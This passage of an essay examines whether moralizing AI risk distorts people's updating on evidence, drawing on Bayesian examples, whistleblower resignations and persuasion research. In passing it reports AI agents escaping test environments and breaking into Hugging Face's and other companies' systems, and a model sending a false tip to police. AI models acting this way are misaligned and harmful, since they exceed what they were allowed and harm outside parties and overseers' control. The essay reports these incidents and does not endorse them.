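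Three years later Richard Jeffrey objected that scientists needn't accept hypotheses at all. They can report a probability and leave the decision to whoever has to make it. Rudner had already replied that settling on a probability is itself a kind of acceptance, and he has a point, since somebody must decide when to stop collecting data. But Jeffrey's division of labour is useful in arguments about AI risk because it separates the decision, which the moral stakes should change, from the probability, which they shouldn't.

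When a harm is a thousand times worse than the burden of preventing it, the threshold for acting is a 0.1% probability of harm. A worse harm lowers that threshold without changing the probability. In the table, Ruth starts at a 10% probability of harm and receives independent pieces of good news, each three times more probable if AI agents are safe than if they are not.

| Harm, as a multiple of the cost of preventing it | Precaution is worth taking above | Pieces of good news before Ruth should drop it |
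|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 11 |

Ruth's estimate falls at the same speed in every row, whether the harm is a broken website or the end of the world. After one piece of good news, it is a little under 4%. She would be right to keep the precaution for longer in the bottom row because the harm is worse, but it would be a mistake to keep her estimate higher for that reason.

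The calculation assumes that the precaution eliminates the risk. A precaution that only halves it is worth taking if the risk is above 0.2%, rather than 0.1%. Many proposed precautions also cost a lot, and a long pause in AI development could lead to deaths by delaying medicines. These drawbacks raise the threshold back to a level where evidence about the risk can affect the decision.

Moral stakes can therefore weaken the motive to look for evidence as well as strengthen it. Reading more helps with a decision only if it could change that decision, so somebody in the bottom row has little reason to read the next report. Bengio writes that "No level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable". Taken literally, this puts the threshold at zero, so whether the risk was 0.01% or 20% would make no difference to what we should do. He probably doesn't mean it that literally, since he is raising money for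 a safer design of AI that will presumably carry some risk too.

Heather Douglas, a philosopher of science, revived Rudner's argument in 2000 and extended it to choices that scientists make before they reach a conclusion. One of her cases was research on dioxins, industrial pollutants that may cause cancer. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers disagreed about which ones showed tumours, and a scientist worried about public health might reasonably count the borderline slides as showing tumours. Douglas argues that moral values may help decide whether the evidence is sufficient but may not replace evidence.

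An AI safety researcher faces the same choice. Suppose she reads 100 records of an AI agent's work and finds 10 clear deceptions and 20 doubtful ones. She could report a rate of 10% or 30%, and the danger of missing real deception is a decent reason to prefer 30%. But her readers can't tell that she has already added a safety margin, and they may add their own. If she, the person who summarizes her study and the journalist who reports it each triple the odds for safety, a 1% risk reaches the public as about 21%. She can avoid this by reporting the clear and doubtful cases separately, and a reader with more to lose can still act on the higher figure.

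### What a resignation is evidence of

More people will say that AI is dangerous than will give up money over it. In Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), Coxon said that he had left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. He still has equity in OpenAI, but the sacrifice makes it hard to argue that his warning was marketing. It is good evidence that he is sincere, though how much evidence it provides about the danger is a separate question.

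Suppose that each employee of an AI company has a 2% chance of resigning over safety in a given year if the risk from AI is high, and a 1% chance if it is low. If Ruth's cousin works there and resigns, the likelihood ratio is 2, and Ruth's estimate that the risk is high should rise from 10% to 18%.

But Ruth heard about Coxon *because* he resigned. If the company has 1,000 employees, the chance that at least one resigns over safety is 99.996% when the risk is low and even closer to 100% when it is high. The fact that somebody resigned therefore has a likelihood ratio of almost exactly 1, no matter how moving the letter is or how much its writer sacrificed. Ruth should have expected to read such a letter eventually, whether the risk was low or high.

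The number of resignations is far more informative. With 20 in a year, the likelihood ratio is about 50, and Ruth should move from 10% to about 85%. With 10, it is about 1 to 23, and she should drop to half a percent. Fifteen or more resignations should raise her estimate, and 14 or fewer should lower it. These results depend on invented figures, on knowing how many people would leave in a normal year, and on employees deciding independently. Coxon urged researchers at other labs to call for different conditions, and if ten friends left together because of him, Ruth should count them as closer to one resignation.

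Actual departure rates are hard to interpret. Fortune (2024) reported an exodus among the OpenAI staff who worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most tasks, which is more informative than a single departure. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former member of that group, suspected that the others who left shared his belief that OpenAI was close to building AGI and not ready for it, but he couldn't speak for everyone. Some may also have left because OpenAI's board fired its chief executive and quickly reinstated him in November 2023.

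Even the 2 to 1 ratio may be too high, since it assumes that people leave because they believe in the danger. In a TIME interview that The Bhutanese reprinted, Coxon said that he had talked to many colleagues before leaving and that they broadly agreed the industry's course carried significant risks. He thought a kind of fatalism kept them there, and that they tried to make their own work as safe as possible. Hubinger puts the chance of extinction above 10% and still works at Anthropic. People who leave and people who stay may differ less about the probability than about whether staying does any good.

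Coxon also told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he was worried about what the pressure to race would do later. So his resignation is weak evidence of hidden misconduct at the company, though many readers may have inferred misconduct from it.

The replies to his post did more to inform the public than the post itself. Besides Hubinger's estimate, they included one from Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic. Marks wrote that senior employees tend to be more worried, that nobody has a reliable way to align these systems, and that models from several developers had broken out of test environments and into real companies. These are specific claims from people with access, and outsiders can check some of them. This is probably the best example in the AI debate of a moral accusation that led to clearer factual claims. But Nolan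 points out that Hubinger's figure is close to the 10% that a typical machine learning researcher gave in a 2022 survey when asked about humanity losing control of advanced AI, so readers who already knew the survey had less reason to update.

### Blame and silence

In a letter of October 8, a month after Coxon left, Bengio called on safety-minded researchers to leave the leading AI companies. He passes no judgment on those who stay, and he grants that they have real reasons to, such as access to far more information than the public has. But he also says that those who truly prioritize safety should go, and a researcher who has stayed on purpose to watch the models could hardly miss the implication that she doesn't truly prioritize it.

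If people act on the call, what each side knows will change. Suppose a company has 100 safety researchers, 40 of whom are seriously worried, and 30 of the worried ones leave. The share who are worried falls from 40% to 14%, although nobody has changed their mind. A manager who asks the team how dangerous the next model is will hear a more optimistic answer. Meanwhile, the public gains 30 people who can speak openly. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about risk. But people who leave can describe only the models they saw.

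Blame can also keep people quiet. An engineer who expects outsiders to treat any admitted failure as proof of complicity has a reason not to admit failures, or not to look for them. Anthropic itself found the false Philadelphia tip and reported it to the police. If companies that disclose failures meet the same anger as those that conceal them, other companies have less reason to search their records. American aviation partly addresses this by letting pilots report their own unintentional errors to a NASA programme, and reporting usually spares them a penalty from the regulator.

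The best-known recent dispute about silence at an AI company concerns OpenAI. In July 2026 a group of its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation.

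OpenAI said that the three had mishandled sensitive information and broken the trust its work depends on. In *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, Forlini (2026) reports that Korbak said the company told him verbally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. Wang said the company's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said she had received that access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests.

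In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni told the company's safety oversight bodies that the handling of the dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". They argued that if conduct that was normal last month is now grounds for dismissal, everybody has to guess what is allowed. OpenAI disputes this, saying in a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the company also denies having abandoned its safety commitments.

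The case is weaker evidence about moral blame than it may look. The three researchers attribute the fear to sudden dismissals and unclear rules, and don't complain of accusations from AI's critics. They are also a party to the dispute, and neither side has published a survey of the staff who remain. If moral language contributes to the fear, it is the company's own. "Breach of trust" is a serious charge, and without details, other employees can't tell which conduct the company considers unforgivable.

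If the researchers are right about the fear, outsiders should read good news differently. Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 10% chance that an AI company has a serious hidden problem. If staff speak freely, she expects to hear about such a problem 80% of the time, so a year without reports of one should lower her estimate to about 2%. If frightened staff would reveal it only 20% of the time, the same year should lower her estimate only to about 8%.

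## The case that moral language changes commitment more than belief

People who think moralizing impedes updating and people who think it sharpens updating both assume that moral conviction changes how people weigh evidence. If it did so strongly, opponents on a bitter issue should respond very differently to the same facts. Political scientists have tested this in dozens of experiments and have mostly found that both sides move modestly towards the evidence. On the third view, Omar's conviction affects what he will do about AI much more than what he thinks is likely. Nearly all of this research is about ordinary political issues, such as taxes and gun control, not AI risk.

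### The backfire effect

In 2005 and 2006, the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler gave undergraduates mock news articles in which a politician made a dubious claim, and some versions included a correction. In two of their five experiments, the correction strengthened the false belief among the students most inclined to hold it. For instance, conservatives who read that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction became more likely to think that it had them. Nyhan and Reifler called this a "backfire effect" in a 2010 paper, which many people took as proof that correcting anyone is counterproductive.

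Two other political scientists, Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter, then ran the test on a much larger scale. In an early version, reported by Poynter (2016), they showed 8,100 people corrections on 36 topics. They found a backfire effect on only one, Iraq's weapons, and it disappeared when they worded the correction more simply. The final version covered 52 topics and more than 10,000 people, according to Mind Hacks' *the backfire effect is elusive* (2018). Nyhan and Reifler later joined Wood and Porter for another experiment. Correcting a statement by Donald Trump about crime made people's beliefs more accurate, whichever candidate they supported. Nyhan (2021), in *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, accepts that backfire is extremely rare.

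Nyhan also describes studies in which people accepted the facts but interpreted them to suit their side, often by choosing whom to blame. An AI enthusiast might accept that the model sent the Philadelphia tip but blame the police for leaving an open form on the internet. She would have updated on what happened without changing her opinion of Anthropic.

### Moving in parallel

Coppock (2022), in *Persuasion in Parallel*, argues that supporters of both American parties update roughly in parallel when they receive the same information. In a draft of the book, Coppock (2021) describes an experiment he ran with Emily Ekins and David Kirby. Some participants read an opinion piece by the Republican senator Rand Paul proposing to replace the American tax code with a flat tax of 14.5%. All participants then rated their support for a flat tax from 1 to 7. Among 860 people recruited online, the article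 raised support by 1.13 points for Republicans and 0.54 points for Democrats. Both effects were about half as large among 518 Washington staffers, journalists and other policy professionals. Democrats who read the article still supported a flat tax much less than Republicans did.

Coppock says that an article or short video typically moves opinion by about five percentage points. The evidence that both sides move in the same direction is much stronger than the evidence that they move equally far. Here, Republicans moved about twice as far as Democrats. In *Conversation Among Critics* (Coppock, Mutz and colleagues, 2023), the political scientist John Sides asks whether a gap that large still counts as parallel movement, or whether motivated reasoning is holding one side back. Andrew Little, another critic, thinks motivated reasoning usually weakens the effect of information without reversing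 it.

Little's point matters because a test for backfire can't detect that kind of bias. Lena gives each report about AI agents less weight than Ruth does, so she falls far behind Ruth as the reports accumulate. She would still pass the test because she moves in the right direction every time.

Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, tried to create conditions likely to produce backfire. They surveyed 2,122 Americans about gun control shortly after the 2016 mass shooting in Orlando. Evidence that gun laws don't work lowered support for stricter laws by 7 or 8 percentage points among people who had favoured them. In another experiment, 1,170 people watched two videos about the minimum wage. Among those who already wanted a high minimum wage, watching two videos opposing an increase lowered their preferred figure by about $1.70, compared with watching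 one video from each side. Across all their experiments, 23 of 24 estimates pointed in the direction of the information. They acknowledge that these averages could hide individuals who moved in the opposite direction.

Their experiment on the death penalty is most relevant to the third view because it measured belief and stance separately. The 683 participants, all clearly for or against the death penalty, each read two invented research reports. Each report found that executions reduce crime, that they increase it, or that there is no clear pattern. Participants then rated, on seven-point scales, whether the death penalty reduces crime and whether they supported it.

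| Participants | Difference in belief that it reduces crime | Difference in support for it |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters of the death penalty | about 1.0 | about 0.7 |
| Opponents of the death penalty | about 1.0 | about 0.2 |

The table compares people who read two favourable reports with people who read two unfavourable ones. Supporters and opponents changed their factual belief by the same amount, but opponents hardly changed their stance. Opponents had little room to become more opposed, but that can't fully explain the result, because each favourable report raised their belief in deterrence by 0.31 points and their support by only 0.07. They seem to have accepted some of the evidence on deterrence but kept objecting to executions for other reasons, much as Omar does with AI agents. Guess and Coppock didn't measure moral conviction, so this explanation is speculative, although many people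 see the death penalty as a moral question.

Liu and Ditto's experiment on the same issue is some evidence against the view that moral language changes commitment more than belief, because essays that made only moral arguments changed what people believed about deterrence. The two results can both be right if people use their moral judgment to decide what is true when they get no evidence, but still respond to evidence when they get some.

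### The same arguments in different styles

If people respond mainly to the content of an argument, its style should matter less. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, tested this by having OpenAI's GPT-4 argue with 1,862 Americans about immigration and 1,819 about whether teachers should bring their own politics into the classroom. GPT-4 used one of four styles:

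- a single generic message
- a single message tailored to what the participant had said about themselves
- a six-turn debate
- a six-turn "motivational interview", a technique from therapy in which the interviewer asks questions that help people persuade themselves

All four approaches moved attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and neither tailoring nor conversation clearly beat the generic message. Petrova (2026), in *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion*, reports that the motivational interview was often the least effective. That fits the idea that content matters most, since the interviewer supplied no arguments. Participants moved closer to their opponents' position, but in most cases they didn't gain respect for those opponents.

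None of the four styles was moral, so the experiment didn't test what words like "wrong" or "reckless" would add. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) did test a moral style in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They had 76,977 British adults talk with AI models about 707 political issues and randomly assigned each model a strategy. One was moral reframing, which means arguing for a position by appealing to values the listener already holds. It persuaded people significantly less than a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. An instruction to provide facts and evidence did best, moving opinion by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for the plain instruction. But moral reframing is much gentler than accusation, so we can infer little from this result about the effect of a phrase like "gambling with our lives".

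People also responded to factual claims whether or not they were true. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Coppock warns that false information persuades people just as true information does. If Ruth and Omar both read a false report about an AI agent and raise their estimates to 25%, they have updated in parallel but moved further from the truth.

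### Refusing to compromise

Moral conviction has clearer effects on what people will accept. In *No Compromise* (2017), the political scientist Timothy Ryan found that people who moralized an issue were more likely to oppose compromises on it, to punish politicians who compromised, and to give up material gains. This held for economic issues as well as social ones.

Moral conviction makes people reluctant to mix with their opponents. Skitka and her colleagues also found in 2005 that groups divided over a moralized issue were less cooperative and had more trouble agreeing on a procedure for settling it. Around the American presidential elections of 2000 and 2004, moral conviction predicted voting or intending to vote about equally well on the left and the right.

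Some of this may be because people who are already active come to see their causes in moral terms. The experiments by Kodapanakkal, Brandt and colleagues on crime-surveillance technology and hiring algorithms avoid that problem, because the researchers decided which message each person read. Moral and non-moral arguments against the technologies both persuaded people, but the moral arguments also made them less willing to compromise. The non-moral arguments made people's attitudes less moralized. This is probably the best evidence for the third view on a subject close to AI, but the researchers measured attitudes to the technologies, not how likely people thought particular harms were.

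Suppose a legislature considers a bill that would require companies to get a website owner's permission before an AI agent under test submits a form. Agents could still browse any site without permission. Ruth and Omar both expect the bill to reduce the chance of serious injury from 25% to 10%. Ruth supports it. Omar opposes it because it would still let companies practise on people who never agreed. His estimate of the danger is the same as Ruth's, though an observer might think he exaggerates it. If the bill fails and nothing better replaces it, the chance of injury stays at 25%. His refusal could still make sense if he expects a stronger bill soon, or if he cares about consent as much as injury.

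### Acting without changing one's mind

People may also do more for a cause without becoming more convinced of it. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI models tried to persuade 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to enter a name and email address on a separate website. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

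The researchers then compared versions of the conversation. The versions that most improved people's opinion of a petition were not the ones that got the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 in one experiment and 0.18 in the other, but 15 versions and 8 strategies are too few to rule out a moderate link. The stronger evidence is that the strategy built on facts was among the best at changing attitudes and the worst at getting signatures. It raised signatures by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that combined all the techniques. Attitudes changed mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already had.

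So belief and action don't always change together, but the experiment doesn't show that moral language moves people to act. None of the eight strategies was explicitly moral. The closest were probably the ones that asked people to imagine regretting their inaction or appealed to their sense of who they are. Still, the experiment is a reason not to treat a surge of signatures on an AI petition as evidence that the public has become more worried, since the organisers may have reached people who were already worried.

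### Fading effects and party cues

Most of these experiments measure opinion within minutes, and the effects fade. Coppock estimates that a third to a half of the effect remains after ten days. Hackenburg and colleagues, studying 707 issues, found that 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation remained after a month. Nyhan gives an example from outside the laboratory. When Barack Obama released his long-form birth certificate in April 2011, more Americans accepted that he was born in the United States, but by 2012 belief had returned to its earlier level.

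How much this matters depends on what happens after the first few weeks. Suppose a news report moves somebody by 5 points and 40% of that, or 2 points, remains a month later. If the remainder keeps fading at the same rate, a new report every month will never move them more than about 8 points in total. If the 2 points are permanent, twelve monthly reports will add 24 points. In the one study where Coppock followed people for 30 days, the effects stopped shrinking after the tenth day, which supports the second possibility. But *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a field experiment, is a reason not to expect effects to build up outside surveys.

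Fading is a serious problem for anyone trying to inform the public, but it isn't good evidence that conviction makes people resist facts, because people also forget information they like. In the flat tax experiment, Republicans recruited online kept about 80% of the effect after ten days and Democrats kept about 58%. That could mean the effects of unwelcome arguments fade faster, but the estimates are too rough to tell.

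Sides raises a different problem, which is that Coppock's claim is about information and deliberately excludes messages about which party supports what. Those messages can push people in opposite directions, and Sides suspects that they make up most of politics. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, tested a related kind of cue by having ChatGPT correct an economic misconception held by each of 2,144 Americans. Telling people beforehand that ChatGPT was biased against their party made the correction 28% less effective, so most of its effect survived their distrust.

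The other main objection is that few people care about a flat tax the way Omar cares about AI agents. But the experiments also covered gun control just after a massacre, the death penalty and immigration, all issues that many people moralize. Long-term trends in opinion on moral issues are mixed. Republicans and Democrats held nearly the same views on abortion in the 1970s and 1980s and have since moved apart, perhaps partly because people changed parties. Support for same-sex marriage rose between 2001 and 2019 in all 25 groups that the Pew Research Center tracked, including Republicans and white evangelical Protestants.

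These comparisons mostly group people by party or by the side they take. But two opponents of the death penalty can differ greatly in how strongly they moralize it, and an average for all opponents can't show whether those who moralize it more gave the evidence less weight.

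## Which attitudes to AI are moralized

Researchers must identify people who moralize an issue before they can test whether those people treat evidence differently. For AI, the fullest attempt to identify them is *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, four studies by Oldemburgo de Mello, Inzlicht, Jason Plaks and others. The researchers measured moral language in headlines, surveyed Americans about particular uses of AI, and later gave some of the same people a task in which they could use AI. They wanted to explain resistance to uses such as art and legal tools, not beliefs about catastrophe.

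### Moral language in the news

The first study covered 69,890 headlines in the Corpus of Contemporary American English, dated 2018 to 2024. AI was moralized in these headlines about as much as vaccines and genetically modified organisms (GMOs). Psychologists have studied moral opposition to these technologies for years. Inzlicht says AI ranked above both. Another version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* reports that moral language surged after the launches of ChatGPT and DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator.

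Inzlicht, introducing an essay by Oldemburgo de Mello, writes that attitudes to AI have shifted from preferences into something moral. These headline figures support that claim only for how the press writes about AI, because they don't measure readers' convictions.

Press coverage of AI also differs between countries. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) analysed 8,924 articles about AI and 4,000 comparison articles on other subjects, published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 English-language news organizations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. Two language models summarized each article's moral in one sentence, then reduced that sentence to a few keywords. Piper and Pearman counted words such as "risk", "safety" and "accountability" as cautionary, and words such as "progress" and "opportunity" as signs of an innovation story.

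North American stories about AI were 15.1 percentage points more likely than those from the other three regions to have a cautionary moral. Piper and Pearman attribute most of the gap to North American news being more negative in general. The models rated 33% of North American AI articles and 41% of the comparison articles as negative. In the other regions, they rated 13% to 15% of AI articles and 15% to 25% of comparison articles as negative. When the researchers adjusted for negativity, the gap shrank to 5.0 points.

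The adjustment for tone probably removes too much. The researchers measured tone by asking the models whether *AI* came across positively or negatively in each story. Stories that make AI look dangerous usually have a cautionary moral, so holding the portrayal of AI constant also removes some of the concern about AI that the researchers were trying to detect. A related problem is that the models also rated the portrayal of AI in the comparison articles, which were not about AI. The part of the gap that reflects particular concern about AI is therefore probably larger than 5 points, though it can't be more than about 15.

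Either way, the study gives little evidence about fear of catastrophe. Its list of cautionary words includes "privacy", "fairness" and "transparency", so a story about a biased hiring tool counts the same as one about extinction. North American coverage was most negative in stories about politics, followed by media, entertainment and law, and more positive in stories about healthcare and finance. The articles also stop two years before the resignations and incidents of 2026.

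### Objections that benefits don't change

For the next three studies, the researchers surveyed representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI, including art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions. Depending on the use, between 6% and 44% of people opposed it. Most of the opponents then gave answers that psychologists take as signs of a moral objection:

- Consequence insensitivity means that they would still oppose the use if it proved safe and beneficial.
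- Quantity insensitivity means that they think a little of it is as wrong as a lot.
- Universalism means that they think it is wrong everywhere, including in places where people accept it.

Yoel Inbar, who co-wrote the paper, had used similar questions for years to study genetically modified food. *In Europe and the United States, Most GE Food Opposition is Moral*, a 2019 talk by Inbar, Scott and Rozin, gives the wording for consequence insensitivity. Respondents say whether they agree that genetic engineering of plants and animals should be "prohibited no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks", and can also say that they don't oppose it. The AI version would apply the same question to, for example, romantic chatbots.

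Most opponents of GMOs say their opposition is absolute. In *Evidence for Absolute Moral Opposition to Genetically Modified Food*, Scott, Inbar and Rozin (2016) found that 64% of Americans surveyed were opposed and that 71% of those opponents, or about 45% of all respondents, were absolutely opposed. In a later comparison of three countries, *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food*, Inbar, Scott and Rozin found that 87.4% of opponents in Germany and 93.1% in France were absolutely opposed.

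Probably fewer people morally oppose AI than GMOs. If 44% of people oppose a use of AI and a bare majority of them disregard its risks and benefits, that is about 22% of the public. For a use that only 6% oppose, it is about 3%. So headlines can be as moralized about AI as about GMOs even though far fewer people object to AI absolutely. In his introduction to a second essay by Oldemburgo de Mello, Inzlicht insists that the moralizers are a loud minority. Absolute opponents may not be a majority of opponents for every use. In an early version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, most opponents disregarded risks and benefits for three of the four uses: art, companionship and legal AI.

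The bigger problem is that people may say yes without having a moral objection. Suppose Ruth opposes romantic chatbots because she thinks they make lonely people lonelier. The pollster asks whether she would ban them no matter how great the benefits and how minor the risks. To answer accurately, she has to imagine a world in which the chatbots help lonely people and predict what she would think there. She may well say yes because she finds that world implausible. The survey would then count her confident factual belief as a moral objection, even though evidence could change it.

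Psychologists have had this argument about GMOs. Gray and Schein (2016), in *No Absolutism Here*, called the opposition "empty absolutism" because the survey questions were hypothetical. They calculated that, among absolute opponents, perceived risk or harm explained 30 times more of the variation in moral judgments than disgust did. Scott, Inbar and Rozin replied that both this figure and the claim that their data contained no evidence of absolutism were false. A later paper, *Is Opposition to Genetically Modified Food "Morally Absolutist"?*, defends the simpler explanation that people oppose the food because they think it is unsafe and of little value. If that is right, good evidence that the food is safe should reduce opposition.

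Inbar and colleagues argued in their talk that the opposition responds specifically to moral counter-arguments. If so, the objection is moral, but people who sound immovable can be persuaded. They wouldn't strictly be contradicting themselves, since the question mentions only risks and benefits, but "absolute" would be a misleading word for them. Inbar and colleagues are careful to write that such people "profess" to be insensitive to consequences.

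The same caution applies to the AI surveys. People who say that no benefit would change their mind are predicting their own behaviour, and such predictions are often wrong. Testing them would mean showing people convincing evidence that a use of AI is safe and helpful, then asking again. The researchers instead asked people to imagine the evidence.

### One attitude or many

The researchers found that people's answers about different uses of AI were correlated closely enough for "a single latent factor" to describe them best. A latent factor is a quantity that is not measured directly but would explain why several measured answers are correlated. In principle, the answers could have been unrelated, since somebody could object to AI art because it copies artists but have no view on AI legal tools.

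Suppose each person has a general level of moral objection to AI that correlates at 0.7 with their answer about each use. If nothing else links the answers, any two of them should correlate at 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49. If the answers for every pair of uses correlate at about 0.49, one factor is enough to explain them. But if answers about art and legal tools correlated at 0.7, and answers about art and companions at only 0.2, the researchers would need at least two factors.

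People can object to some uses of AI more than others even if a single factor underlies their attitudes. Similarly, a single ability can explain most of the results of a maths test with both easy and hard questions. Somebody with a moderate objection to AI might oppose romantic companions but accept chatbots, while somebody with a strong objection might oppose both.

The researchers interpret the factor as a general moral sentiment about AI rather than separate judgments about the risks and benefits of each use. They also found that moralizers usually justified their opposition in practical terms, which fits Inzlicht's suspicion that the practical reasons come afterwards. But a single factor shows only that the answers are correlated. General distrust of AI companies could produce it, and so could the factual belief that AI is unreliable, since that is a reason to oppose both legal tools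 and companions. The early version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* concluded that the moral attitude comes first and shapes the rationalizations. Correlation can't establish that order, and the newest abstract no longer includes the claim.

*Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) examined what distinguishes acceptable uses of AI from unacceptable ones. It surveyed 589 Americans about 100 ways to use or treat AI, with each participant seeing 12. For each one, participants first ticked any qualities that applied (risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural, or reducing accountability), then rated how acceptable it was from 1 to 7.

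| What someone does | Acceptability (1 to 7) | Called it risky | Saw a benefit | Called it unnatural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thanks an AI assistant | 6.01 | 0% | 60% | 19% |
| Shuts down an AI that claims to be conscious and asks to continue | 5.24 | 29% | 39% | 38% |
| Is constantly rude to a voice assistant | 2.82 | 20% | 8% | 45% |
| Feeds an AI false data to bias its results | 1.50 | 57% | 45% | 34% |
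| Lets an AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons | 1.31 | 94% | 8% | 62% |

Perceived risk clearly doesn't fully explain which actions people find acceptable. More people called it risky to shut down the apparently conscious AI than to be rude to a voice assistant, yet people found the shutdown far more acceptable. Ninety-five percent called the false data dishonest.

Eriksson and colleagues predicted the acceptability of each of the 100 uses with a formula fitted to the other 99. The five qualities explained 91.4% of the variation between uses, while risk and benefit alone explained 69.6%. So the public's verdicts depend heavily on the risks and benefits people expect from a use, and the other three qualities add a good deal.

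The 91.4% is probably too high, because people who disliked a use may have ticked every bad quality on the list. The researchers checked this by averaging the ticks of those who found a use acceptable with the ticks of those who didn't, so that approval couldn't drive the result. The five qualities then explained 46.6%, which is still a lot for such a strict test but about half the original figure.

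The check also covered factual beliefs. People who accepted a use and people who rejected it largely agreed on which uses were riskiest (a correlation of 0.69) but hardly agreed on which were beneficial (0.20). The agreement on risk is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants critics and enthusiasts to discuss it, but a correlation compares rankings better than levels. If critics rated every use exactly twice as risky as enthusiasts did, the two groups' ratings would still correlate perfectly. The moral coherence studies of parents and viruses found shifts in level, which this correlation would not detect.

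The two studies can both be right because they explain different things. Oldemburgo de Mello and her co-authors explain why some people object to AI more than others do, and Eriksson and his co-authors explain why some uses attract more objections than others. Omar may object more than Ruth to every item on the list, even though both think handing over nuclear weapons is worse than generating a picture. But the second study is a reason not to treat moral sentiment as an alternative to judgments about risk and benefit, since most people seem to use both.

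It also found that people with more experience of AI considered its uses more acceptable, though the correlation was a modest 0.22. People with experience of a particular use tended to see more benefit and less risk, dishonesty and unnaturalness in it. Trying AI might have changed their minds, or people who already liked the idea might have been more likely to try it.

### Refusing AI at a cost

The researchers' fourth study is their best answer to the objection that surveys record only what people say. They invited people from two of the earlier surveys back, 75 and 573 days later, and gave them a grading task on which using AI would have been to their advantage. For each standard deviation increase in moralization score in the original survey, AI use was 42% lower.

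Somebody one standard deviation above the average scores higher than roughly five people in six. If a person with an average score used AI for ten pieces of work, somebody one standard deviation higher would use it for about six, and somebody two standard deviations higher for three or four. The score still predicted AI use more than a year later, which suggests that the survey measured something more stable than a passing mood.

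It doesn't show that the moral attitude caused the refusal. People who think AI grades badly might score high on moralization because they see little good in AI, and might also avoid using it for grading. The 42% could reflect either that reason or a moral one. On average, people also don't seem to have followed an absolute rule, since those with fairly high scores still used AI for some of the work. But a few of them may have refused entirely while others behaved much like everyone else.

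As with taboo trade-offs, even a purely moral refusal needn't involve a factual mistake. Someone who refuses to use AI because they think its makers stole from writers can still judge accurately how much it would have helped them. The fourth study measures how much people will give up for their objection, which is evidence of commitment. A separate question, such as how accurate they expected the AI's grades to be, would have been needed to find out whether their beliefs were wrong.

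### From companions to catastrophe

These surveys don't directly measure how people think about existential risk. They asked about uses of AI that a person can take up or refuse, and extinction risk isn't an individual choice. Someone might refuse all AI art yet think extinction warnings are marketing, and Hubinger takes extinction seriously yet works for a company that sells AI. The general sentiment might well extend to catastrophe, but testing that would require adding questions about catastrophe to the survey and seeing whether one factor still fits.

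The question about consequences would also give odd results if pollsters asked it about existential risk. Suppose it asked whether companies should be forbidden to build AI that outperforms humans at everything, no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks. Somebody who opposes building it because they think it has a 10% chance of causing extinction should say no, since their reason would disappear if the risks were minor. The survey would count them as open to evidence about consequences, although they might score high on Skitka's moral conviction questions. Somebody who thinks that making an artificial mind is playing God should say yes, even if they think the chance of extinction is zero.

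A survey that used only the consequence question could therefore miss many of the people who feel most strongly about extinction. A survey that used only Skitka's questions would count both people as holding moral convictions, though only the first has a reason to change position when risk estimates change. A good study of AI risk would need both measures and a separate question about probability.

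The study would also need to show people real evidence. Suppose 1,000 people answer all three sets of questions, and 200 of them say they would ban such systems whatever the risks and benefits. They then all read a reassuring report on AI safety whose quality everyone accepts. If all 1,000 lower their estimate of the risk from 20% to 10%, moralizing hasn't impeded updating, even if the 200 still want the ban. If the 200 move only to 19% while the other 800 move to 10%, Inzlicht has good reason to worry that moralizing impedes updating.

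## Whether moral conviction makes people discount evidence

Nobody seems to have run that study on AI risk, but researchers have run simpler versions on other subjects. They measure how strongly people moralize an issue, show them evidence about it, and check whether people with strong convictions treat the evidence differently. One of the most direct, *Seeing the same evidence differently* (Political Psychology, 2026), reports a two-wave survey experiment in which American adults evaluated scientific knowledge and expert recommendations. People rated these more highly when the content supported their existing policy position, which is ordinary biased assimilation. The bias was strongest for attitudes that people held with strong moral conviction.

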